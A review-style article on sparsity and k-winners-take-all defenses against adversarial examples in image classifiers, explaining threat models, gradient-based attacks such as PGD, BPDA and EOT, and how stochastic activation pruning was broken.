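# Sparsity and winner-take-all defenses against adversarial examples, and how they were broken

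## Adversarial examples, overlapping features and the case for sparsity

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. Most research concerns pictures. An attacker changes the pixels by amounts a person would overlook, and an image classifier (a neural network that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes) returns a wrong label, often with high confidence. Researchers first described the effect in deep networks in 2013. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used a single calculation per picture to raise the error rate of a simple classifier of handwritten digits to 99.9%. They changed pixels by up to a quarter of their range, which leaves the digits easy for a person to read.

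Between 2018 and 2021, several groups tried to block such attacks with sparsity, forcing most of a network's internal activations, or most of the numbers describing its input, to zero. They hoped this would leave attackers less to exploit. Some of these defenses failed against attacks that other researchers designed specifically for them, and others never faced a decisive test. These results also bear on a later theory that attributes adversarial examples to networks storing many features in overlapping directions, since sparsity looks at first like a remedy for overlap.

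### What the attacker may do

Testing a claim of robustness requires a threat model, which specifies what the attacker may do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides the threat model into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goal may be any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). The capability is usually a limit, ε, on how far the attacker may move the input under a chosen measure of distance.

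Let δ be the difference between the altered input and the original. The ℓ∞ norm of δ is its largest entry, ignoring sign, so an ℓ∞ limit of ε lets the attacker change every pixel value by up to ε. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line length, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$, so an ℓ2 limit lets the attacker trade one large change against many small ones. The ℓ0 norm is the number of entries that change, however much each one changes. An ℓ0 attack is often visible but easy to carry out physically. *Robust Adversarial Learning via Sparsifying Front Ends* (Gopalakrishnan, Marzi and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a small sticker placed on an image.

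The standard test case is CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with an ℓ∞ limit of ε = 8/255. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels and three colour channels, which makes 3,072 numbers, and the attacker may change each number by up to eight of the 255 brightness steps, or about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a public leaderboard that fixes this limit for ℓ∞ and a limit of 0.5 for ℓ2. Changing every number by the full ℓ∞ limit moves the image an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 limit, so robust accuracies from the two settings are not comparable. The ℓ∞ case was the leaderboard's most commonly reported task according to *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021), and *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*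 (2026) still uses it.

The 2021 paper argues that perturbations of this size are unrealistically strong, because even simple detectors can detect them almost perfectly. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm limits match real threats badly, but they defend testing with them, arguing that a model that fails against small bounded changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. That argument is enough for judging the sparse defenses, because their designers chose norm limits themselves. An attack that stays within the chosen limit therefore refutes the claim of robustness.

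A model's clean accuracy is its accuracy on unmodified inputs, and its robust accuracy is the share of inputs it classifies correctly whatever the attacker does within the threat model. Researchers usually can't compute robust accuracy exactly. Croce and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard for norm limits, even when the network has a single layer. Researchers instead run an attack and measure the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly. This gives an upper bound, since a better attack might find adversarial examples that this one missed. Mathematical certificates give lower bounds, which are often much too low. When a defense's reported robust accuracy falls from one paper to the next, it is usually because someone has tightened the upper bound for the same model.

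The established way to raise robust accuracy is adversarial training, in which the designer trains the model on adversarial examples generated against it as training goes on. In symbols, one looks for weights θ that solve

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(x+\delta,\, y;\, \theta)\Big],$$

where x is an input, y its true label and L the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the designer's. In Goodfellow and colleagues' early version, training of this kind cut a digit classifier's error on adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9%, though against a weak attack. The method costs clean accuracy. The robust CIFAR-10 models charted in *VanillaBench* (2026) reach 82–94% clean accuracy and 27–64% robust accuracy at ε = 8/255, and those with a directly matched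 ordinary network fall 4.8 to 7.8 percentage points short of it on clean images. Much of the appeal of a sparse layer was that it might buy robustness more cheaply.

### How an attacker searches

The rest of the threat model is what the attacker knows. In the white-box setting, the attacker knows the architecture, the weights and the defense. If the defense uses randomness, the attacker knows the distribution but not the particular draws. This assumption follows Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, that a system should stay secure even when everything about its design is public. The designer of an adaptive attack uses this knowledge to tailor the attack to the particular defense.

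White-box attackers mostly follow the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives, for each pixel value, the direction of change that raises the loss fastest. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues takes one step of size ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps and corrects itself on the way:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t, y))\big).$$

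Here α is the step size and Π clips every pixel value back to within ε of the original image. The search usually begins at a random point in the allowed region. With ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, a pixel can move from its original value to the edge of its range in four steps. Later steps can move it toward the opposite edge, because the gradient changes as the other pixels change. For an ℓ2 limit, the attacker replaces the sign of the gradient with the gradient scaled to unit length, and Π shrinks δ whenever its length exceeds the limit.

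Other attacks need less information. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds adversarial examples on a substitute model and tries them on the target, which works because different networks tend to make the same mistakes. In Goodfellow and colleagues' experiment, an ordinary network misclassified 40.9% of the examples made against an adversarially trained one. In a score-based attack, the attacker queries the target itself, makes small changes to the input and estimates a gradient from how the class probabilities change. Decision-based attacks use only the final label. In the best known of these, the Boundary Attack, the attacker moves along the border between the right label and a wrong one to find points closer and closer to the original picture, which takes a large number of queries.

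A white-box attacker can do everything these attackers can and more, so the weaker attacks should succeed less often. If they succeed more often, Carlini and colleagues treat that as strong evidence that something is wrong with the gradients. RobustBench's standard test, AutoAttack, partly guards against this problem by running four attacks in turn: two variants of PGD, one attack that minimises the size of the perturbation, and one score-based attack. Each attack runs only on the images for which the earlier ones failed.

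### When the gradient misleads

Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients stop pointing towards adversarial examples that still exist. For example, if a defense turns a smooth loss into a step function, the gradient is zero on every step and a gradient-based attack stalls. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defenses from a single conference and found that seven relied on this effect. They broke six of the seven completely and one partially, using techniques that also became the standard tools for attacking sparse defenses.

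One of them is backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. Suppose that a designer puts a cleaning step g in front of an ordinary classifier f, so that the whole system computes f(g(x)). Let g be a denoiser with hard cut-offs, whose derivative is zero or undefined nearly everywhere. The gradient of the whole system is then useless. But a denoiser is supposed to return roughly the picture it received, so g(x) ≈ x, and the attacker can pretend that its derivative is that of the identity function, namely 1. This gives

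$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat x} \;\approx\; \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat x)}.$$

The attacker runs the picture through the real denoiser, computes the classifier's gradient at the cleaned picture, and uses that gradient to alter the original. The same method works for a layer deep inside a network that has no useful gradient, if the attacker can find a smooth function that resembles it. The attacker uses this substitute only in the backward calculation. When Athalye and colleagues also used it in the forward calculation, the attack became far weaker or failed. Because each step is slightly wrong, BPDA often needs more steps than plain PGD.

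Randomness calls for a different repair, expectation over transformation, or EOT. The attacker runs the model n times on the same input, with fresh random choices each time, and computes a gradient on every run. Call these gradients $u_1, \dots, u_n$. The attacker then follows their average,

$$\bar u = \frac{u_1 + u_2 + \cdots + u_n}{n},$$

which estimates the gradient of the model's expected output, because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients.

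If a classifier randomly shifts each picture before classifying it, the gradient for one pixel might be +3 on half of the draws and −1 on the other half. The true average is +1, so the attacker should brighten the pixel. The gradient from a single draw has the wrong sign half the time, but the average over 30 draws has the wrong sign fewer than three times in a thousand.

Neither BPDA nor EOT can be applied automatically, because BPDA needs someone to devise a substitute and EOT may need many draws per step. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) conclude in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that no fixed procedure can replace studying the particular defense. For the same reason, RobustBench excludes models whose gradients are generally zero, models with random components and models that solve an optimization problem while classifying. Sparse defenses often have one of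 these traits. Some prune activations at random, and others solve an optimization problem by searching iteratively for a sparse description of the image. The RobustBench leaderboard is therefore of little help in judging them.

### Small pushes and overlapping features

Goodfellow and colleagues explained that changes too small to notice can have large effects because they add up across many inputs. Take a unit that sums n inputs, each multiplied by a weight of average size m. An attacker who can change every input by ε matches the sign of each change to the sign of its weight, which shifts the unit's output by εmn. For a CIFAR-10 picture with n = 3,072, ε = 8/255 and a modest m of 0.01, the shift is about 0.96. If the signs of the changes were random and the weights equal in size, most of the changes would cancel and the typical shift would be about 0.017. The advantage of choosing the signs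 grows with the square root of n, so even a purely linear model is vulnerable when its input has many dimensions.

The newer account applies this sum to the network's internal features instead of the pixels. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curved edge or a dog's snout. Researchers usually model it as a direction in activation space, whose axes are the neurons of a layer. If feature i has direction $v_i$ and strength $a_i$, the layer's activations are approximately $h = \sum_i a_i v_i$. A layer of d neurons can fit at most d mutually perpendicular directions, but it can hold more features if their directions overlap a little. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls this superposition. In its opening demonstration, a network stores five features in two dimensions by spreading them out as a pentagon. The number of nearly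 perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension, so larger spaces can hold far more features.

The price is interference, a false reading on one feature caused by activity on others. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write the reading of feature j, with directions of unit length, as

$$v_j^\top h = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\,(v_j^\top v_i).$$

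The first term is the feature's true strength. The second is the sum of the other features' strengths, each weighted by its overlap with j. On ordinary inputs few features are active, so the second term stays small.

Suppose a layer has 100 neurons, each carrying its own feature, and one further feature, the target, points equally along all of them, with the value 0.1 in each place. The target has length 1, since 100 × 0.1² = 1, and overlaps by 0.1 with each of the other 100 features. An attacker pushes each of those features by 0.05 in the harmful direction. One push adds only 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 to the target's reading, which is too little to notice, but all 100 together add 0.5, as if the target were half present in the picture. If the direction of each push were chosen at random, the total would reach 0.5 only if all 100 happened to go the harmful way. The contributions would usually mostly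 cancel, leaving a typical error of about 0.05.

Gorton and Lewis (2025) point out in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that a network can gain some protection by learning a negative bias that cancels small readings. In the example, a threshold of 0.2 on the target is four times the typical random error, so it would hide almost all of these errors, but it would not block a reading of 0.5. Training tunes such thresholds to the interference from ordinary data, which hardly ever contain the combination that an attacker supplies.

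Now suppose the designer deletes small activations. Take a picture that activates one of the 100 features at strength 1 and none of the others, so the target reads 0.1 through ordinary interference. The attack raises every neuron by 0.05, which raises the target's reading to 0.6. If a rule keeps only the five largest activations and sets the others to zero, one neuron stays at 1.05 and four stay at 0.05, and the target reads 0.125. The attack's contribution has shrunk from 0.5 to 0.025, in proportion to the share of neurons that survive. The rule seems to have removed the attack while leaving the real signal almost unchanged.

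That conclusion assumes an attacker who ignores the rule. The hundred pushes have a combined ℓ2 length of 0.5. An attacker with the same ℓ2 budget who knows that only five neurons will count can put about 0.22 on each of five. This adds 0.11 to the target's reading, which is well below 0.5 but more than four times what the attack that ignores the rule achieved. Selection also creates a new weak point wherever the fifth and sixth largest activations are nearly equal, because a tiny push can switch one neuron off and the other on. The rule also weakens real signals. If the target were present at strength 1, it would add 0.1 to each of the hundred neurons, and the rule would cut its reading from 1 to 0.05. On these neurons the attack looks the same as a weak but genuine appearance of the target, so no rule based on size alone can separate the two. Whether deletion helps depends on whether the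 real signal is concentrated in a few of the coordinates the rule acts on.

### Why designers expected sparsity to help

Researchers designed sparse defenses for quite different reasons. One was to leave the attacker fewer directions in which to change the input. In *Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers*, Marzi, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2018) started from Goodfellow's sum. If an attack works by adding up N small changes, a filter that passes only K of N coefficients should weaken it. They proved that, for a random linear classifier and a perturbation too weak to alter which coefficients survive, the effect of an attack designed without regard to the filter falls to about K/N of its original size. For an attacker who knows the filter, the guarantee is looser by a factor that grows slowly with N. They used a wavelet basis because it concentrates natural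 images in few coefficients, which is the condition the deletion example depends on.

A second motive was to remove small perturbations as noise. Marzi and colleagues and Gopalakrishnan and colleagues both appeal to human vision, arguing that people disregard small disturbances because they attend to key features. On this view, strong activations carry the content and weak ones carry mostly what the attacker added. *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness* (2018) gave the idea some loose experimental support at the time. It reported that networks with sparser weights and activations resisted ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks better than dense ones, up to a threshold beyond which the network lost too much capacity.

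Other designers wanted to disrupt the attacker's search for adversarial examples. Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019) concluded from earlier work that accurate classifiers will always have adversarial examples, so in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* they asked whether a network could make those examples hard to find instead of removing them. Their activation function, k-WTA, keeps the k largest values in a layer and sets the rest to zero. They chose it because this produces sudden jumps, which leave the gradient undefined at a dense set of inputs. Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, treated defense as a game between designer and attacker, in which the best strategy is generally a random one. They therefore dropped activations at random, with weaker ones more likely to be dropped.

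Xiao and colleagues trace winner-take-all functions to 1980s models of biological circuits, and Dhillon and colleagues mention an earlier defense that drew on biology to argue for compressed representations sensitive to few input dimensions. Neither group bases its case on resemblance to the brain, which would have been weak evidence of robustness because a circuit can resemble cortex and still be easy to attack.

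These motives lead to different predictions. If sparsity removes directions or filters out perturbations, adversarial examples within the perturbation limit should become rarer, and every competent attack should find fewer of them. If sparsity hides gradients, the examples remain and only some attacks miss them. PGD should do badly in both cases, so distinguishing them requires an attack that does not depend on the model's own gradient, or one that repairs the gradient.

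These designers argued from linear sums, signal processing, game theory and broken gradients. None of them mentioned superposition, and their work was interpreted in terms of overlapping features only later. Elhage and colleagues drew the connection in September 2022 using a toy network. Without superposition, the weights that reconstruct the first feature are (1, 0, 0, 0, …). With superposition, they look like (1, ε, −ε, ε, …), where ε now stands for a small overlap, so an attacker can alter the reconstruction of that feature by changing the other inputs. Gorton and Lewis have since argued that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples, while Stevinson and colleagues hold that it is sufficient but not necessary to produce them. The 2022 experiment also ran into the difficulty that had troubled the sparse defenses. When the inputs were extremely sparse and the network's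 units were at zero 99% of the time, gradient descent struggled to find attacks, which Elhage and colleagues attributed to gradient masking. They derived the attacks algebraically instead.

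## Stochastic activation pruning: dropping weak activations at random

Stochastic activation pruning (SAP) sets a random subset of each layer's activations to zero every time a network classifies an image, sparing strong activations more often than weak ones. Dhillon and colleagues designed it to be added to trained networks without retraining. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner reported in 2018 that they had broken it completely, but they had run their attack on a faulty implementation of the defense. A different attack, published in 2020, broke a correct implementation.

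### How the pruning works

Take a layer with activations $h_1, \dots, h_a$. SAP turns their sizes into probabilities and draws r units from the layer with replacement, so it can draw the same unit several times. A unit that never comes up goes to zero. A unit that comes up at least once survives, and SAP divides its activation by the chance it had of surviving:

$$p_j = \frac{|h_j|}{\sum_k |h_k|}, \qquad \tilde h_j = \begin{cases} \dfrac{h_j}{1-(1-p_j)^r} & \text{if unit } j \text{ comes up at least once,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

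Here $(1-p_j)^r$ is the chance that all r draws miss unit j. For a layer of four units with activations 4, 3, 2 and 1 and four draws, the numbers are:

| Activation | Chance on each draw | Chance of surviving four draws | Value if it survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.87 | 4.60 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.76 | 3.95 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.59 | 3.39 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.34 | 2.91 |

On average, about 2.6 of the four units survive. The weakest unit is usually dropped, but when it survives, its activation enters the next layer at nearly three times its original value. Multiplying the last two columns gives the first (0.34 × 2.91 ≈ 1), so each unit's average output equals its original activation. Dhillon and colleagues wanted this property because it lets a trained network keep working without further adjustment.

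The designer chooses only r, the number of draws, which Dhillon and colleagues give as a percentage of the number of units in the layer. They settled on 100%, or one draw per unit. With many more draws, almost every active unit survives and the network behaves like the original, while far fewer draws reduce accuracy on ordinary images too much.

### The argument from game theory

Dhillon and colleagues describe defense as a zero-sum game. The designer picks a probability distribution π over altered versions of the network, the attacker picks a distribution ρ over permitted perturbations, and the attacker gains whatever loss the designer suffers:

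$$\min_\pi \max_\rho \; \mathbb{E}_{p\sim\pi,\; r\sim\rho}\big[J(M_p(\theta),\, x+r,\, y)\big].$$

In this formula, J is the classifier's loss, $M_p(\theta)$ is one altered version of the network, and r is the perturbation. The best strategies in such games are generally mixed: each player chooses at random, as in rock-paper-scissors. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) illustrates this with two classifiers and a point at which an attacker can always fool either one. If the designer picks a classifier by coin toss, any attack on that point fails half the time.

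The coin toss helps because no single perturbation fools both classifiers. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) proves, for its version of the game, that some random mixture does better in the worst case than any given deterministic classifier. It builds the mixture by pairing a classifier with a second one that is the best response to the optimal attack on the first. SAP instead mixes thinned copies of one network with the same weights, and nothing in its design stops one perturbation from fooling nearly all of them. The game-theoretic argument for randomizing therefore gives no reason to expect SAP's randomization to work.

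Dhillon and colleagues used the same analysis to find the attacker's best response, which amounts to expectation over transformation (EOT), so they tested SAP against an attacker who averages gradients over SAP's random choices.

### The original results

The main tests used CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-20, a fairly small image network, which classified 89.8% of clean pictures correctly. Dhillon and colleagues attacked it with the fast gradient sign method, averaging each gradient over 100 random draws when SAP was on. Without SAP, accuracy fell to 66.3% when the attacker could change each pixel value by one brightness step out of 255, and to 56.4% at two steps. SAP raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points at one step, 16.3 at two and 12.8 at four, but lowered it by 6.5 points on clean pictures and 5.2 points at sixteen steps.

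They also trained a network on a mixture of 80% clean and 20% adversarial pictures. Its accuracy was only 75.0% on clean pictures, and 72.9%, 70.9% and 67.5% on adversarial pictures at limits of one, two and four steps. SAP on the ordinary network beat adversarial training at the two smallest limits, by 5.6 and 1.8 points. Adding SAP to the adversarially trained network changed accuracy little at small limits but raised it by about eight points at sixteen and thirty-two steps.

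Dhillon and colleagues also tested SAP in networks that play Atari video games. Without an attack, SAP lowered scores in all six games, by 4.5% to 65.8%. Under attack, it raised most scores, in one case by 3,426%. That increase is so large mainly because the undefended player was scoring so little.

Dhillon and colleagues also tested other kinds of randomness, including ordinary dropout (which deletes units regardless of how strongly they activate), random noise on weights and on activations, and random pruning of weights. None matched SAP, and they called the reason an open question. They also tried keeping only the largest weights, with no randomness. This gave no protection at low levels of pruning because, they explained, an attacker can compute the sparse network's gradient and send the perturbation through the surviving weights.

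An iterative attack offered a clue to why SAP seemed different. It moved each pixel value by one brightness step at a time, and when it attacked SAP through SAP's own gradients it averaged ten draws per step. Dhillon and colleagues also ran the attack on the undefended network and tried the resulting pictures on SAP. The accuracies were:

| Largest change, in brightness steps | No defense | SAP, attacked through its own gradients | SAP, attacked through the undefended network |
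|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.8% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| 1 | 66.3% | 82.0% | 75.2% |
| 2 | 50.1% | 80.2% | 67.0% |
| 4 | 31.0% | 76.7% | 50.8% |

Pictures made without reference to SAP fooled it far more often than pictures made against it. At a limit of one brightness step, the iterative attack takes a single step, so its result can be compared directly with the earlier test. The attack grew stronger as the gradient became less noisy. Accuracy was 82.0% when the attacker averaged SAP's gradient over 10 draws, 78.5% with 100 draws, and 75.2% with the undefended network's gradient, which has no pruning noise. Dhillon and colleagues attributed the pattern to the computation and noise involved in attacking SAP directly. A thousand draws for 512 pictures would have taken about six hours on eight graphics processors.

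### The 2018 attack and its correction

Athalye and colleagues wrote that SAP's designers had tested it only with single gradient steps, although the published paper includes the iterative test above. Their attack used PGD with the gradient summed over ten random draws at every step. They first had to fix the backward calculation, which divided by numbers very close to zero and made the gradients explode. This can happen because SAP rescales each surviving activation by dividing it by its chance of survival, which is tiny when the activation is tiny.

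With the fault repaired, they reported that accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 9% at ε = 0.015 (about four brightness steps) and to 0% at ε = 0.031 (about eight). Accuracy at ε = 0.031 was still below 10% when they counted an attack as successful only if the network misclassified the picture ten times out of ten, a rule more favorable to the defense. These figures are for SAP without adversarial training.

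In a talk about their attack, Athalye and Carlini (2018) acknowledged that they might have made mistakes and noted that their code was public. Their copy of SAP did contain errors, which Carlini and Guneet Dhillon, the defense's lead designer, corrected in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (2020). The copy classified each picture from one random pass, whereas the original averages the output of several. It also drew twice as many samples as a layer has units. In the four-unit layer above, doubling the draws raises the weakest unit's chance of survival from 0.34 to 0.57, so the copy pruned much less than the real defense.

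The averaging attack fails against SAP as its designers specified it. Even after more than 10,000 steps, the attack produced the attacker's chosen wrong class less than half the time. Adversarial examples transferred from the undefended network succeeded 70% of the time. Dhillon and Carlini then used BPDA, keeping SAP in the forward pass and taking the gradient from the undefended network, which reduced accuracy at ε = 0.031 to 0.1%.

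The 2018 conclusion therefore stands, but the figures of 9% and 0% do not describe the real defense. In 2022 Gao, Shumailov and colleagues re-ran the 2018 attack in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, with ten draws per step and with one, and both versions succeeded on every picture. They concluded that SAP had too little randomness for the attack to need averaging over several draws per step, since a 500-step attack already averages across its steps. But they used the 2018 attackers' code, so they were probably testing the faulty copy as well.

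Attackers had a better method than averaging against SAP, but averaging remains a strong attack on many random defenses. *DRIFT* (2025), which proposes a newer random defense, reports that its robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 fell by about 19 points when the attacker averaged 20 draws per step instead of 5.

### Why the undefended gradient works

SAP's rescaling supplies that better gradient. It makes each unit's average output equal its original activation, so if the network were linear, the average output of many SAP passes would equal the undefended network's output. Real networks are nonlinear, so the two can differ. Suppose a unit in the next layer adds the first of the four activations, subtracts the second and third, and outputs zero whenever the result is negative. Without SAP, it computes 4 − 3 − 2 = −1 and outputs zero. When SAP drops the second and third activations but keeps the first,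 it outputs 4.60, so its average is above zero. These differences build up from layer to layer. Still, SAP kept 83.3% clean accuracy against the original 89.8%, which suggests that the two networks compute much the same thing, and the undefended network has a noise-free gradient that takes only one backward pass to compute.

SAP classifies a picture by averaging its outputs over several passes, and *Stochastic Security* (2020) observes that a classifier defined by the average over its randomness is deterministic. Averaging over more passes therefore leaves less randomness to hinder an attacker.

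In the earlier hundred-neuron example, a push of 0.05 on every neuron raised the target's reading to 0.6, and keeping only the five largest activations cut it to 0.125. With SAP and 100 draws instead, the one strong neuron nearly always survives. Each of the other 99 survives about 57% of the time, but when it does, it enters the next layer at 0.088 instead of 0.05. The target's average reading is still 0.6, and a single pass typically differs from that by about 0.04 at most. SAP removes many of the attacker's small pushes on any one pass, but enlarging the rest cancels, on average, any effect the sparsity might have on interference.

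Gao and colleagues prove a related result for defenses that randomly alter the input. In their simplest model, inputs are single numbers scattered around −1 or +1 with a standard deviation of 1, and the classifier reports the sign. If the attacker may shift an input by 0.5, their formulas give 84% accuracy on clean inputs and 69% on attacked ones. If the designer adds random noise with the same standard deviation and adjusts the classifier to it, accuracy falls to 76% and 64%. The share of correctly classified inputs that withstand the attack rises slightly, from 82% to 84%, so the defense appears to help even though it classifies fewer attacked inputs correctly. A majority vote over many noisy copies restores the original classifier and its weakness. SAP acts inside the network, so the proof does not cover it directly, but its averaging has a similar effect.

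Randomness can still help a defender. Däubener and Fischer (2022), in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, point out that an attacker computes a perturbation on one set of random draws while the network classifies the result on another. The attack direction is therefore never perfectly aligned with the network being attacked, and extra draws by the attacker reduce the mismatch without removing it. In their CIFAR-10 networks, increasing the dropout rate from 0.3 to 0.6 raised accuracy from about 43% to 47% against a single-step attack that averaged 100 draws. SAP's 0.1% accuracy at ε = 0.031 rules out an advantage of that size there.

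The advantage also depends on how many tries the attacker gets. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) consider an attacker who submits the same picture repeatedly. If a random classifier gets it right 95% of the time, the chance of twenty correct answers in a row is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, whereas a deterministic classifier gives the same answer every time. They also fixed the random choices in three other defenses and attacked them again. Two kept essentially all their robustness, and the third's accuracy under attack fell from 88% to 67%, so most of the protection in those defenses came from something other than randomness. SAP had almost no other protection, as the attack through the undefended network showed.

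## The k-winners-take-all defense and its reported results

The k-winners-take-all activation (k-WTA) is deterministic, unlike stochastic activation pruning, so the same picture always activates the same units. Xiao and colleagues wrote that they wanted adversarial examples to be "evasive rather than eliminated". In their white-box tests, k-WTA raised accuracy under attack with every training method they tried, but Tramèr and colleagues later reduced that accuracy almost to zero.

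### Keeping the k largest activations

Most image networks pass each unit's value through a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive values alone and turns negative ones into zero. What a unit passes on then depends only on its own value. With k-WTA it also depends on the competition. For a layer with values $y_1, \dots, y_N$,

$$\phi_k(y)_j = \begin{cases} y_j & \text{if } y_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest values,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

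If several units tie for the last of the k places, the layer keeps the one with the lowest index. Layers differ in size, so a single k would keep a larger fraction of the values in a small layer than in a large one. The designer instead chooses a sparsity ratio γ, and a layer of N units keeps k = ⌊γN⌋ values (γN rounded down). Xiao and colleagues found no clear gain from varying γ between layers and used one value for the whole network.

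A convolutional layer produces a grid of values for each of its filters. k-WTA can be applied to each grid separately, but Xiao and colleagues got the best results by joining all the grids into one vector and keeping its k largest values. A layer with 64 filters and 32 × 32 grids has 65,536 values, of which k-WTA keeps 6,553 at γ = 0.1. Some filters or parts of the image may have no values kept. Finding the k largest of N values takes time proportional to N, as ReLU does, so k-WTA adds little computation. The rest of the architecture stays the same.

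### How a tiny change makes a large jump

In a layer of five units with γ = 0.4, two units win. A unit in the next layer computes a weighted sum of the winners' values. A tiny change in the picture might lower unit 2 by 0.01 and raise unit 3 by 0.01.

| Unit | Weight into the next layer | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.01 | 2.00 |
| 3 | −2 | 2.00 | 2.01 |
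| 4 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 1 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

Before the change, units 1 and 2 win and the next unit receives 3.00 + 2 × 2.01 = 7.02. After the change, units 1 and 3 win and the next unit receives 3.00 − 2 × 2.01 = −1.02. With ReLU in place of k-WTA, the same change would move the next unit's input from 3.52 to 3.48.

An attacker who computes the gradient before the change gets no warning of this. Unit 3 is switched off at that point, so the gradient takes no account of it, and the predicted effect of the change is a drop of 0.02 instead of 8.04. In general, when unit j displaces unit i, the next layer's input jumps by

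$$(W_j - W_i)\,x^*,$$

where $W_i$ and $W_j$ are the weights leaving the two units and $x^*$ is the value they share at the moment of the swap. ReLU units also switch on and off, but they do so at zero, where they contribute nothing, so the output has no jump. A k-WTA unit switches at whatever value it takes to finish in the top k.

As long as the winners in every layer stay the same, a k-WTA network is a linear function of its input, and its gradient describes exactly how the output changes. The input space divides into regions, each with its own linear function, and the output jumps at the borders between them. How much this hinders an attacker depends on how small the regions are.

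### How often the winners change

Xiao and colleagues' first theorem concerns a single layer with m inputs, l units, zero biases and independent, normally distributed weights W, as in a network before training. Write $\mathcal{A}(Wx)$ for the set of winners on input x. Making a picture uniformly brighter or darker scales every value in the layer equally and leaves the winners alone, so the theorem counts only the part of a change at right angles to x. Let x′ = c(x + Δ), with c positive and Δ perpendicular to x. If

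$$l \;\ge\; C\,\frac{m}{\gamma\beta}\,\log\frac{m}{\gamma\beta},$$

then, with probability at least $1 - 2^{-m}$,

$$\mathcal{A}(Wx') \ne \mathcal{A}(Wx) \quad\text{for every } x' \text{ with } \frac{\|\Delta\|_2^2}{\|x\|_2^2} \ge \beta.$$

C is a constant whose value the proof doesn't specify. The formal version also requires γ to be below 0.48 and no unit to have unusually large weights. So the wider the layer, the smaller the change that is certain to alter the winners.

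The networks in the experiments have far too few units to meet the condition if it is taken literally. For CIFAR-10, m is 3,072. If a picture's pixel values have a root-mean-square of 0.5, changing each by 8/255 gives a β of about 0.004. With γ = 0.1, the theorem then requires more than 120 million units even if C is only 1. The first layer of the ResNet-18 that Xiao and colleagues tested has 65,536.

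But the theorem covers every direction of change at once, while an attacker moves in one direction at a time. Suppose the 65,536 values are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. At γ = 0.1, the gap between the last winner and the first loser is then typically about 0.0001. A full-sized perturbation chosen without regard to the weights shifts each value by about 0.06, hundreds of times the gap, and replaces about 290 of the 6,553 winners. Even a single attack step of 0.003 would replace nearly thirty. The practical claim that an attacker keeps crossing borders is therefore much more likely to hold than the theorem's condition suggests.

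The theorem supports the claim that gradients will be unreliable, which is all Xiao and colleagues needed it to do. It does not involve labels, and a change of winners need not change the classification. The proof also does not bound the distance from a picture to its nearest adversarial example.

Their analysis pulls two ways on the choice of γ. With fewer winners, a unit needs a higher value to win, so each swap causes a larger jump. But the condition in the theorem also gets harder to meet as γ shrinks, which suggests that the borders become rarer and the attacker gets longer stretches of usable gradient. The same normal-distribution model puts rough numbers on both effects:

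| γ | Winners | Value at which units swap | Winners replaced by a full-sized perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13,107 | 0.84 | about 460 (3.5%) |
| 0.1 | 6,553 | 1.28 | about 290 (4.4%) |
| 0.05 | 3,276 | 1.64 | about 170 (5.2%) |
| 0.01 | 655 | 2.33 | about 44 (6.7%) |

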